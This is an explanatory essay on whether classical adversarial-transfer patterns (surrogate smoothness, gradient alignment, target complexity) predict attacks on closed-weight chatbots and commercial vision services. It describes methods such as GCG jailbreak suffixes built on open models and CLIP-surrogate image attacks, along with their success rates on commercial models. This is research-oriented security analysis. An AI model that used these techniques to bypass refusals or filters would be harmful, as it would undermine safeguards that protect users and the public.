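# Do the transfer patterns of classical classifiers predict attacks on closed-weight frontier models?

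## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, a change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice, yet make the model report something that is not in the picture. Adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another, even when the second model has a different design and was trained on different data.

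Transfer matters because of how AI companies release their models. Some companies release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Others keep the parameters of their strongest models private and sell access through a service. These models are closed-weight. An attacker can study an open-weight model for as long as they like, develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on a closed-weight model. Can the attacker, or the company being attacked, predict whether it will work?

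The best-known candidate answers come from much smaller models. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a set of patterns and tested them on classifiers that sort handwritten digits, Android apps and faces. Commercial chatbots are very different from these classifiers, so the patterns may not hold for them.

### An image attack and a text attack

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes an input on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the target. The attacker can inspect the surrogate's parameters but not the target's. An attacker who has the target's parameters can attack it directly, without a surrogate, which is called a white-box attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of transfer between classifiers, also requires that the attacker send the target no queries while building the input. This strict condition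 is useful because an attacker who probes the target and adjusts the input is learning about the target itself, so a success is weaker evidence of transfer.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a recent example with images in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They picked a photograph to alter and a second image whose content they wanted the target to report. They then altered the photograph until three open surrogates represented it much as they represented the second image. One altered photograph got six commercial models to describe the market scene in the second image. This attack was targeted, meaning it sought one chosen wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, which is easier because every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one.

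The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the attacker may change the picture. Nie and colleagues let each colour value of each pixel move by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. For digit images, Demontis and colleagues instead capped the overall distance between the original and the altered image, so the two budgets have no common unit. Raising the budget from 8 steps to 16 increased the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack against GPT-5.4 from 52% to 77.2%.

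The surrogates in that experiment were versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions but cannot hold a conversation. They can stand in for a chatbot because of how vision-language models work. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision encoder first turns the image into a series of vectors. A projector converts those into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, and the language model takes them in with the user's text and writes a reply. Developers often use an existing encoder. LLaVA, an open-weight model, uses CLIP, according to *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025), and developers generally train the projector first while keeping the language model frozen. In such a model, everything the language model receives from the image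 has passed through the encoder. If a closed model's encoder resembles CLIP, an image that misleads CLIP is more likely to mislead the closed model too, but outsiders usually do not know which encoder a closed model has.

Text attacks are usually meant to bypass a language model's refusals. The model learns from a huge amount of web text, some of it dangerous or abusive, so developers train it further to decline requests such as one for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, a slow process of setting up scenarios that misled the model.

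Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced the manual work with an automatic search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to append to the request, using the surrogate's gradients to choose token swaps that make a compliant reply more likely. Because GCG needs gradients, Zou and colleagues ran it on open-weight chat models, chiefly Vicuna, and then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots, where success rates ranged from 2.1% to 84%. Later targets have been harder to attack. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GCG prompts built on the open-weight Qwen3-8B worked on OpenAI's o4-mini 2.0% of the time.

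The terms used for image attacks fit text attacks only loosely. An adversarial suffix is visible, so the closest equivalent to a perturbation budget is the suffix's length. The attacker also doesn't need one exact output, because any reply that carries out the request is enough.

### What a success rate counts

These percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion of success. In the study by Nie and colleagues, the target model writes one caption for the altered image and one for the image it should resemble, and a second language model scores how similar the captions are. An attempt succeeds if the score is above 0.5. Their 77.2% on GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't involve harmful requests and isn't comparable to the 84% for GCG.

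Two jailbreak success rates can measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that gave GCG one try per request and a rival method the best of 392. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, on a setting that makes the replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Success rates also depend on the judge that scores the replies. In one of their worked examples, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives two equally vulnerable systems average rates of 60% and 46%, because it errs in different directions on each.

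*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) describes many cases in which a commercial service's model had begun a harmful answer and a separate filter cut it off. An attack success rate from such a service measures the model and the filter together, so a low rate does not show that the input failed to transfer to the model.

### Three rules, stated as predictions

The classical work yields one prediction about the surrogate, one about the target, and one about how the two relate. All three depend on the input gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a model's loss (its measure of error) changes as the input changes. They also depend on complexity, which is how freely a model can fit its training data. In the classical studies, researchers set complexity mainly through regularization, a penalty during training that keeps the model from fitting every quirk of its examples.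 A strongly regularized model is smoother, meaning that its loss changes gradually from one input to the next.

The surrogate rule is that smoother, more regularized surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. Later work adds that some families of models make better surrogates than others. The reasoning is that a jagged surrogate has many dips and peaks that other models don't share, so an attack that exploits one of them is less likely to work elsewhere. Demontis and colleagues measure jaggedness by loss variance, which is how much a surrogate's loss at a given input changes after retraining on a fresh sample of data.

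This rule can be tested fairly on a closed model because the attacker controls everything that has to vary. A researcher would train several versions of one surrogate that differ only in regularization, use the same attack and budget for each, and record a predicted ranking before sending any input to the target. If attacks from the smoother versions transfer better, both to this target and to other closed models, the rule holds for those models. Comparing downloadable models gives much weaker evidence because they differ in architecture, data and size all at once, and Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models that share a learning algorithm.

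The alignment rule says that attacks should transfer better when the surrogate and target have more closely aligned input gradients. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Transfer should rise with alignment because a change that raises the surrogate's loss will then raise the target's loss as well. Confirming this on a closed model would require computing the alignment of several surrogates with the target on unaltered inputs, and then finding that the best-aligned surrogates gave the most successful attacks. The provider could already run this test, but a customer could not.

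Under the target rule, low-complexity targets resist transferred attacks because their input gradients are small, so an input change of a given size changes their loss only a little. A clean test would compare two versions of one closed model, identical except for regularization, on the same set of transferred inputs. Attacks should succeed less often on the more regularized version, and its measured gradients should be smaller. Finding that one company's chatbot resists better than another's would not confirm the rule, because the companies train differently and the difference could just as easily come from refusal training or a filter.

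### What the provider hides

An outsider can therefore measure the surrogate's smoothness, but estimating loss variance requires training the surrogate repeatedly on new data. This is quick for a digit classifier but takes a great deal of compute for a large language model. The other two predictors, gradient alignment and the complexity of the target, depend on the closed model's internals. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that alignment "cannot be directly measured in black-box scenarios".

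An attacker who cannot see a model's gradient can still estimate it if the service returns numerical scores. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) explains how, by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. This suits image classifiers that report their confidence, but the simplest version needs about one query for every value in the image, or about 150,000 queries for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method is harder to apply to language models because text can only change by whole tokens and the services return very little numerical information. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now expose a single log-probability for each token the model produces.

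Basic facts about the models are missing as well. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that training data and training compute are among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The secrecy about data matters for transfer because a classical attacker ideally builds the surrogate from data like the target's, and with a closed model the attacker cannot know how close the match is.

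Researchers rely on proxies instead, including several for size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates parameter counts from how many obscure facts a model can recall, using a test calibrated on 93 open-weight models. Its 90% band extends about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters means roughly 100 to 900 billion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives lower bounds from how well a model continues famous texts. Ellis and colleagues use log-probabilities and response times, and their size estimates for open models above three billion parameters were off by up to about 53% on average.

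None of this measures complexity in the classical sense. A parameter count does not indicate how strongly the developer regularized the model, and a very large model can be smooth. Later papers sometimes use "complexity" to mean depth or parameter count, but their findings about size do not concern classical complexity, so they neither confirm nor refute the target rule.

The usual stand-in for gradient alignment is representation similarity, the degree to which two models agree on which inputs lie close together in their internal vector spaces. Computing it also requires access to the target's internals. Nie and colleagues measured it between their CLIP surrogates and two open-weight targets. For a closed model, the researcher has to assume that it resembles the open ones. Predicting attack success from similarity then takes two steps, from similarity to gradient alignment and from alignment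 to success, and each needs its own evidence.

### Explaining past results and forecasting new ones

A pattern can fit every existing result and still be of little use for predicting results on a new model. Demontis and colleagues computed alignment and attack success for the same pairs of small classifiers and found that the two were correlated, which helps explain why some attacks transferred and others did not. To make a forecast, a researcher must choose a target that played no part in finding the pattern, state which inputs or surrogates should do best, and only then run the attack. It must also be possible for the result to prove the forecast wrong.

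In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aimed for a similar standard. In their view, a good predictor should need very little information about the two models or the attack, predict failures as reliably as successes, and separate strong successes from weak ones. Their predictor was the overlap between the features that two image networks extract from the same pictures. It correlated with attack success at 0.56. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, it accounts for roughly a third of the variation, well short of their standard. The method also requires the target's feature vectors, which a chatbot does not provide.

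Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, are more pessimistic. They note that transfer studies report averages, whereas some attackers need to know whether one input will fool one target. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom an 80% chance of success is unacceptable. To test what such an attacker could predict, they assumed one who knew the target's architecture, training method and training data, but not the random starting values of its parameters. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digit images and tested them all on 100 targets that differed only in those starting values. They concluded that predicting whether a given input will fool a specific target is practically impossible without the target's parameters.

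Their results still allow a weaker kind of forecast. The share of targets that an input fooled depended heavily on the original image, with an average standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same digit image and 0.18 across the whole set. Somebody who had tried a few versions of an image on their own models could have made a decent guess at how often the next version would transfer, but not at which targets it would fool. That doesn't help the traveller at the airport, but it is enough for somebody who can send thousands of jailbreak attempts and loses nothing when most of them fail.

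## Where the patterns come from: a derivation and tests on small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues based their patterns on the approximation that a smooth loss function is almost linear close to any given input. The input gradient is therefore enough to estimate how a small change to the input will affect the loss. They used this to work out how much an attack built on one model should harm another.

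### The derivation

An input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The attacker adds a list of changes, d, to the input. The budget ε limits the length of d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The target's input gradient is g, and the surrogate's is s.

Demontis and colleagues measure how well an attack transfers by the target's loss on the altered input. For a small change, the approximation is

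target's loss after the change ≈ target's loss before it + d · g

where d · g means multiplying each change by the matching entry of g and adding up the products.

The attacker cannot see g, so they pick the d that most raises the surrogate's loss. Under the same approximation, the best choice is to spend the whole budget moving along the surrogate's gradient. That makes d equal to ε s / ‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Putting this d into the first line gives

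rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (s · g) / ‖s‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, so only its direction matters. An attacker who has the target's parameters can use g itself in place of s. The cosine is then 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖, the most that any attack within the budget can achieve under this approximation.

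The target rule comes from ‖g‖, the size of the target's gradient, which determines how much a white-box attack can raise the loss. The alignment rule comes from cos θ, the fraction of that increase that a transferred attack achieves.

Loss variance, the measure behind the surrogate rule, does not appear in the formula. Demontis and colleagues justify using it by how attacks work in practice. Their attack takes many small steps, typically about a hundred, and recomputes the surrogate's gradient at each one. If the surrogate's loss is jagged, the attack can get stuck on a peak that the target's loss does not have.

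The surrogate rule therefore has less theory behind it than the other two, but a result on malware detectors fits the reasoning. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compares a one-step attack with a stronger multi-step attack, both built on a neural network. The one-step attack was worse at fooling the network but better at fooling a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The paper attributes this to the stronger attack having adapted too closely to the surrogate.

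### A worked example

Suppose the input has two numbers, the budget is 0.1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A white-box attack moves the input by (0.06, 0.08) and raises the loss by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. The table compares this attack with attacks from two surrogates, and also shows all three on a target whose gradient is five times smaller.

| Gradient that the attacker follows | Change to the input | Cosine with target's gradient | Loss rise, target gradient (3, 4) | Loss rise, target gradient (0.6, 0.8) |
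|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own (white-box) | (0.06, 0.08) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate (4, 3) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| Surrogate (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate (4, 3) keeps 96% of the white-box effect on both targets. With (4, −3), the gain from changing the first number exactly cancels the loss from changing the second. Shrinking the target's gradient weakens every attack by the same factor but does not change which surrogate is best.

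The cosine is exact only when the budget limits the overall length of the change. Many image attacks limit each pixel separately, and the best attack then moves every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. If each number in the input may move by up to 0.1, the surrogate gradient (4, 3) and the target gradient (3, 4) both lead to the change (0.1, 0.1), so the transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.7, as much as the white-box attack does. A surrogate gradient of (4, −3) leads to (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the target's loss by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment must change slightly for other kinds of budget.

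### When a higher loss means a wrong answer

An attack can raise the loss without changing the target's answer. The classifiers in these experiments choose between two classes by computing a score, and the loss is the score for the correct class with its sign reversed. If that score is 0.3, raising the loss by 0.48 lowers the score to −0.18, and the classifier gets the input wrong. Raising the loss by 0.096 lowers the score to 0.204, and the answer is still right.

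Whether the target with the smaller gradient is safer depends on how its gradient came to be smaller. Suppose we divide all of the first target's scores by five. Its gradient shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), but the input's score also shrinks to 0.06, and a loss rise of 0.096 is again enough to flip the answer. The rescaled model makes exactly the same decisions as before, so it can't be more secure.

Whether an attack works depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, the line where the answer changes. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) approximates this distance as the gap between two classes' scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. In the example, the distance is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06, both before and after the rescaling. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives an exact condition for a linear classifier,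 whose gradient is the same everywhere. The attack works only if the part of the change that points towards the boundary is longer than the distance to it. With a budget of 0.1, a transferred attack therefore needs a cosine above 0.6.

Regularization protects a target only if it shrinks the gradient more than it shrinks the scores. Checking this requires counting wrong answers as well as measuring gradients, and Demontis and colleagues did both.

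### Experiments on digits and Android apps

The first experiments used images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, without using the targets' outputs to train the surrogates. They then altered 1,000 test images. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different splits of the data.

The tests used five learning algorithms that have gradients. Three draw a straight boundary between the classes, namely a linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and a ridge classifier. The other two, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, can draw curved boundaries. Each algorithm produced a weakly regularized, high-complexity model and a strongly regularized, low-complexity one, with settings that gave similar accuracy on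 unaltered images. Random forests served as extra targets but not as surrogates, because they have no usable gradient.

An image has 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. A budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white, or to change every pixel by about 0.07. The attack used the whole budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, because earlier work had found that inputs misclassified with high confidence transfer better than inputs that barely cross the decision boundary.

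The second dataset contained about 120,000 legitimate Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. For each app, it recorded whether each feature, such as a permission or a suspicious web address, was present. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features and altered 1,000 malicious apps so that detectors would classify them as legitimate. They added at most 30 features per app and removed none, because removing one might have stopped the malware from working.

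The table gives the average error across all twelve targets on transferred inputs. In each cell, the first figure is for a weakly regularized surrogate and the second is for a strongly regularized one. The budget was 2 for the digits and 30 added features for the apps.

| Surrogate | Digits, all surrogate data | Digits, 20% of surrogate data | Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% → 69% | 41% → 64% | 43% → 62% |
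| Logistic regression | 31% → 51% | 51% → 57% | 53% → 64% |
| Ridge | 21% → 43% | 18% → 39% | 25% → 44% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 57% → 68% | 57% → 64% | 51% → 62% |
| Neural network | 56% → 66% | 55% → 58% | 58% → 62% |

Stronger regularization improved the surrogate in every row and column. It helped the linear SVM far more than the neural network, which matters because modern surrogates are neural networks. On the digits, the advantage of stronger regularization also shrank at a budget of 5, where most surrogates, smooth or not, fooled nearly every target.

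Demontis and colleagues tested whether these differences were due to chance by counting how often the smoother surrogate won across the ten repetitions. For the digits, at a budget of 1, the p-value was below 0.01 for all five algorithms. With ten comparisons, a p-value that low means the smoother surrogate won every time. For the apps, the p-values were 0.02 or lower. The result is reliable for these two datasets, but the ten repetitions reused the same data, so they are not evidence about other tasks.

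The column for 20% of the surrogate data matters because attackers may not be able to collect much data. With about 1,200 digit images instead of 5,900, no strongly regularized surrogate lost more than eight percentage points.

### Do low-complexity targets resist?

The strongest evidence for the target rule comes from white-box attacks. At a budget of 1 on the digits, the weakly regularized linear SVM misclassified 96% of attacked images and the strongly regularized one 19%. The corresponding error rates for the neural networks were 31% and 21%. The low-complexity version did better for all five algorithms, again with p-values below 0.01, and had smaller gradients. In an example with the RBF SVM, Demontis and colleagues report a gradient size of 0.16 for the high-complexity version and 0.08 for the low-complexity one. Because the error rates count wrong answers, the benefit must involve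 more than a rescaling of the scores.

Transferred attacks gave the rule much weaker support. When the attacks came from a strongly regularized neural network, the two linear SVM targets got 24% and 12% of the images wrong, as the rule suggests. But both neural network targets got 13% wrong, and both RBF SVMs got 7% wrong. On the Android data, with five added features, white-box attacks fooled the weakly regularized network 57% of the time and the strongly regularized one 35%. For attacks transferred from the strongly regularized network, the errors were 27% and 30%, respectively. The strongly regularized target also had a higher error on unaltered apps, 11% against 5%. It had the lower error when the attacker could add ten features, 50% against 58%.

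The formula suggests that this happens because regularization shrinks the target's gradient but can also bring it closer in direction to other models' gradients. On the digits, the strongly regularized neural network surrogate had an average alignment of 0.30 with the weakly regularized linear SVM and 0.81 with the strongly regularized one. The most damage an attack can do to a low-complexity target is therefore smaller, but a transferred attack does a larger share of it. Demontis and colleagues' advice that defenders should prefer low-complexity models is well supported for white-box attacks, but the benefit against transferred attacks depends on which effect is larger.

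Resistance to transferred attacks can also be misleading. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, tested detectors of cyberattacks on electricity grids. One detector, an SVM with a simulated quantum kernel, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.56, where chance was about 0.50. A transferred attack reduced this only to 0.52 because it was a poor match for the detector, while a white-box attack reduced it to 0.01.

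### How well alignment predicted success

One reason to expect different models to have aligned gradients is that they learn to solve the same problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regressions that learn similar weights from different images of 3s and 7s. In a linear model the weights determine the direction of the gradient, so the two models are vulnerable to similar changes.

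Demontis and colleagues measured alignment on unaltered inputs for every pairing of the ten models that have gradients. They compared it with the ratio of the error from the transferred attack to the error from a white-box attack on the same target. The correlation was 0.91 for the digits and 0.69 for the Android apps. Alignment also correlated, at 0.99 and 0.91, with how similar the surrogate's and target's adversarial changes were, but this is less impressive because the attack computes those changes from the gradients.

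The correlation of 0.91 is the best evidence for the alignment rule on small classifiers, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for forecasting. First, the hundred pairings involve only ten kinds of model, so they are not a hundred independent tests. Second, alignment predicts success relative to a white-box attack. This can help an attacker choose between surrogates for one target, but predicting which of two targets is easier to fool also requires the size of each target's gradient and its inputs' distances from the boundary.

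The surrogate's fit to the data can also matter a great deal. Islam and Shihavuddin found that attacks between two detectors transferred over four times more strongly in one direction than in the other, but the asymmetry disappeared once they fitted the surrogate properly. An attacker who looked only at the types of model would have wrongly attributed the asymmetry to them.

### Limits of the classical results

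The digit results show why Demontis and colleagues compare complexity, gradient size and loss variance only within one learning algorithm. The weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable, and models with curved boundaries tended to be more robust than the simpler linear ones. The target rule therefore does not mean that simpler types of model are safer.

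In an earlier paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five types of classifier on all ten digits and tested each one's adversarial images on the others. Images built on logistic regression fooled an SVM 91% of the time and a decision tree 87% of the time. Logistic regression is a smooth surrogate, so this result is consistent with the surrogate rule. The neural network, a much more flexible model, was the hardest target, with error rates between 1% and 38%. Its resistance does not contradict the target rule, because that rule does not cover comparisons between different types of model.

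The derivation does not cover random forests, and their results depended on how many features the attack changed. On the digits, a budget of 1 was enough to raise the forests' error to between 43% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that separated 8s from 9s by testing whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed nearly every pixel slightly, it was likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. On the Android data, the attack changed only a few features, most trees were unaffected, and the forests' error never rose above 15%.

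The surrogate rule also failed for poisoning, in which the attacker inserts harmful examples into the training data instead of altering an input to a finished model. The best surrogates for poisoning generally had a similar level of regularization to the target. When poison made up 20% of the digit training data, a weakly regularized linear SVM had a 29% error rate if the surrogate was also weakly regularized, but only 10% if it was strongly regularized. Demontis and colleagues think this is because a poisoning attack optimizes a quantity that varies little when the surrogate is retrained, so smoothness helps less and alignment matters more. Even so, the correlation between alignment and relative success was only about 0.3. Some poisoning attacks also did more damage when transferred than when built on the target itself. The formula rules this out, so the white-box maximum holds only within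 the approximation.

### Assumptions that larger models may not meet

The derivation depends on three assumptions about the attack and the two models:

- The attacker makes small, continuous changes, so the gradient at the original input still describes the loss at the altered one.
- The surrogate and target share an input space, meaning that both take the same list of numbers, so there is an angle between their gradients to measure.
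- The surrogate and target perform the same task and have the same loss, so an input that counts as a failure for one also counts as a failure for the other.

Token strings violate the assumption that changes are small, because nothing lies halfway between one token and another. Suppose moving an input a distance t changes the loss by 2t − 3t². The gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate for a move of 0.05 is a rise of 0.1, close to the true 0.0925. For a move of 1, the estimate is a rise of 2, but the loss falls by 1. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that make language models malfunction, criticizes earlier searches for overlooking that such estimates are most accurate close to the starting point.

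GCG, the search method for adversarial suffixes, partly corrects for this. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that GCG uses gradients only to narrow the possible token swaps, then runs the model on each remaining candidate and keeps the best. The attacker therefore knows that the suffix lowers the chance of refusal on the surrogate, even if the gradient estimates were poor. A transfer attack has no such check on the target, and the derivation does not imply that a large jump that helps on one model will help on another.

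The Android experiment doesn't settle this worry, although its features were also all-or-nothing and the surrogate rule still held. Three of the five algorithms were linear, and for a linear score the gradient estimate is exact however large the change. A language model is far from linear. Adding a feature to an app is also simpler than rewriting a text. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) points out that a small numerical change to the representation of a text may not correspond to any plausible text. It proposes instead measuring an attack by the cost of the permitted edits it uses.

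Language models often lack a shared input space as well. GCG's gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Two models with different vocabularies may divide the same suffix into different tokens, so their gradients have different shapes and the cosine is undefined. An attacker can still send the same text to both models, but testing the alignment rule requires another way to compare the models.

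The assumption of a common task and loss fails for open-ended answers. The digit classifiers had only one possible wrong answer for each image, and the loss tracked it directly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that no formula defines a harmful reply to a jailbreak. Attackers optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help, and somebody then has to judge what the target wrote. A suffix might change the loss in the formula as the attacker hoped, by making the target more likely to agree, but still fail because the target writes nothing harmful.

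Rando and colleagues add that searching over tokens is so inefficient that it is close to random search, and that human experts often find better jailbreaks than optimization does. This complicates any test of the rules on language models. A suffix optimized on a surrogate may fail on a closed model because the two models have little in common, or because the search found only a weak attack on the surrogate.

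Adversarial images for vision-language models are an intermediate case. The attacker can still make small changes to pixels, and the surrogate and the target start from the same picture, although they may resize it differently. But a CLIP surrogate and a chatbot perform different tasks and have different losses.

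## Deep image classifiers: laboratory findings and tests on commercial services

Deep image classifiers meet the derivation's assumptions better than chatbots do, because the surrogate and the target label the same picture. They are also far larger than the classifiers Demontis and colleagues studied, and companies were selling access to them years before ChatGPT. Tests on them therefore show whether the patterns hold for larger, closed models without the complications of text and open-ended answers.

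### The first attacks on remote services

The earliest tests used services that train a classifier on a customer's data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to Amazon's service, which returned a classifier that was right 92% of the time. They knew the training data but not what type of model Amazon had trained.

To build a surrogate, they asked the service to label 100 digit images and trained a model on the labels. They then used the model's gradients to create more images, sent those for labelling and retrained. After 800 queries, digits altered using a logistic regression surrogate fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time. The same method fooled a classifier hosted by Google 89% of the time. The attack on Amazon could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the limit of 16 steps in 255 that Nie and colleagues used against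 GPT-5.4.

With the same 800 queries, a neural network surrogate fooled Amazon's classifier only 87% of the time. This doesn't clearly support the surrogate rule, because Amazon's classifier turned out to be a logistic regression, like the simpler surrogate, whose advantage may have come from matching the target. After 6,400 queries, the two surrogates performed about equally, at roughly 97% and 96%. The experiment also doesn't meet the strict definition of a transfer attack, because the surrogates were trained on labels from the target.

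In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked the image recognition service sold by the company Clarifai without querying it to build a surrogate. They did not know its model, training data or list of labels. Instead they used five public networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were ResNets of different depths, and the other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, came from different families of network.

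Untargeted attacks transferred well among the five networks. An image that fooled one network also fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted attacks almost never transferred. The second network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time.

Clarifai's results were similar. Of the targeted images built on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the original picture, but only 2% received labels close to the target, similar to the same images' 1% to 2% success rate on the other four open networks. Images built by attacking an ensemble of four networks at once did better, with 76% receiving unrelated labels and 18% receiving labels close to the target. The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai's vocabulary differs from ImageNet's.

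The typical change to a pixel value was about 31 steps for the ensemble images and 24 for the VGG-16 images, so heavier distortion may account for some of the rise from 57% to 76%. It is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because Liu and colleagues found that larger changes did not help single-surrogate attacks produce the chosen label.

### Why chosen labels rarely transferred

To see why the two kinds of attack differed, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish step by step in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one at random. They mapped the label each network gave at every point. The region in which a network answered correctly had a similar outline for all five networks. An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of this region, so an image that fools one network will often fool the others.

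Further from the original photograph, the wrong label varied from network to network. No network's map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack that only follows the gradient will seldom reach a chosen label, even on the surrogate. The maps cover a single photograph, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0. Most untargeted attacks transferred anyway, which seems to contradict the alignment rule, but the size of the changes to the images could explain much of the conflict. A typical change of less than 2 steps per pixel value was enough to fool the surrogate, while the images that transferred had changes of about 23. If the loss were linear, a change nearly twelve times larger would make up for a cosine of only 0.09.

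That estimate is rough because the gradient changes over such distances. On the maps, even moving the photograph in the direction that should have made VGG-16 more confident of the right answer eventually produced a wrong one. So attacks can transfer often despite low alignment when the budget is large. Better-aligned pairs may still transfer more often.

### Four cloud platforms and 36,000 images

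Mao, Fu and colleagues ran a much larger test of commercial services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). They attacked object recognition on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud, and the classification of faces as male or female on all but Google, which did not offer it. Using 200 photographs for each task and 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, they produced 36,000 adversarial images.

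Most of the surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. The researchers trained each depth with and without pretraining on all of ImageNet, and on three versions of the data. The first was unmodified, the second added flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, and the third added adversarial images with their correct labels. A smaller comparison used VGG-16 and Inception V3. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 out of 255, which left faint visible noise.

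Scoring the attacks was difficult because the platforms return several labels with confidence scores, and may label a baseball "sports". Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels were acceptable for each object and ignored labels with low confidence scores. They counted an attack as misleading the platform if no acceptable label remained, and separately as a match if the platform gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate.

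Averaged over the ResNet surrogates, the object attacks succeeded against Google 23% of the time, Baidu 19%, AWS 7% and Alibaba 6%. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the platforms' security by these rates, because they depend on the lists of acceptable labels and on confidence thresholds that differed between platforms.

They then used regression to estimate how much each factor mattered. The choice of platform explained about 64% of the variation in attacks' success at misleading the object recognizers. The attack method explained another 24%, while pretraining and the version of the training data together explained about 1%. The surrogate's depth explained no measurable share.

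### Six laboratory claims

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six claims from laboratory studies. The claims came mainly from Liu and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues, and a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers by Su and colleagues.

| Laboratory claim | Result on the platforms | Verdict of Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Both had success rates above zero | Partly consistent |
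| One-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones, and attacks that seek the smallest change transfer worst | Broadly the same order | Consistent |
| Less complex surrogates are better | A surrogate of medium depth can beat shallower and deeper ones | Inconsistent |
| Images built on VGG networks transfer everywhere, while others stay within their own family | No family stood out | Inconsistent |
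| Allowing a larger change to each pixel helps | The overall length of the change matters more | Partly consistent |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two scores helps | The gap between probabilities is a better guide | Inconsistent |

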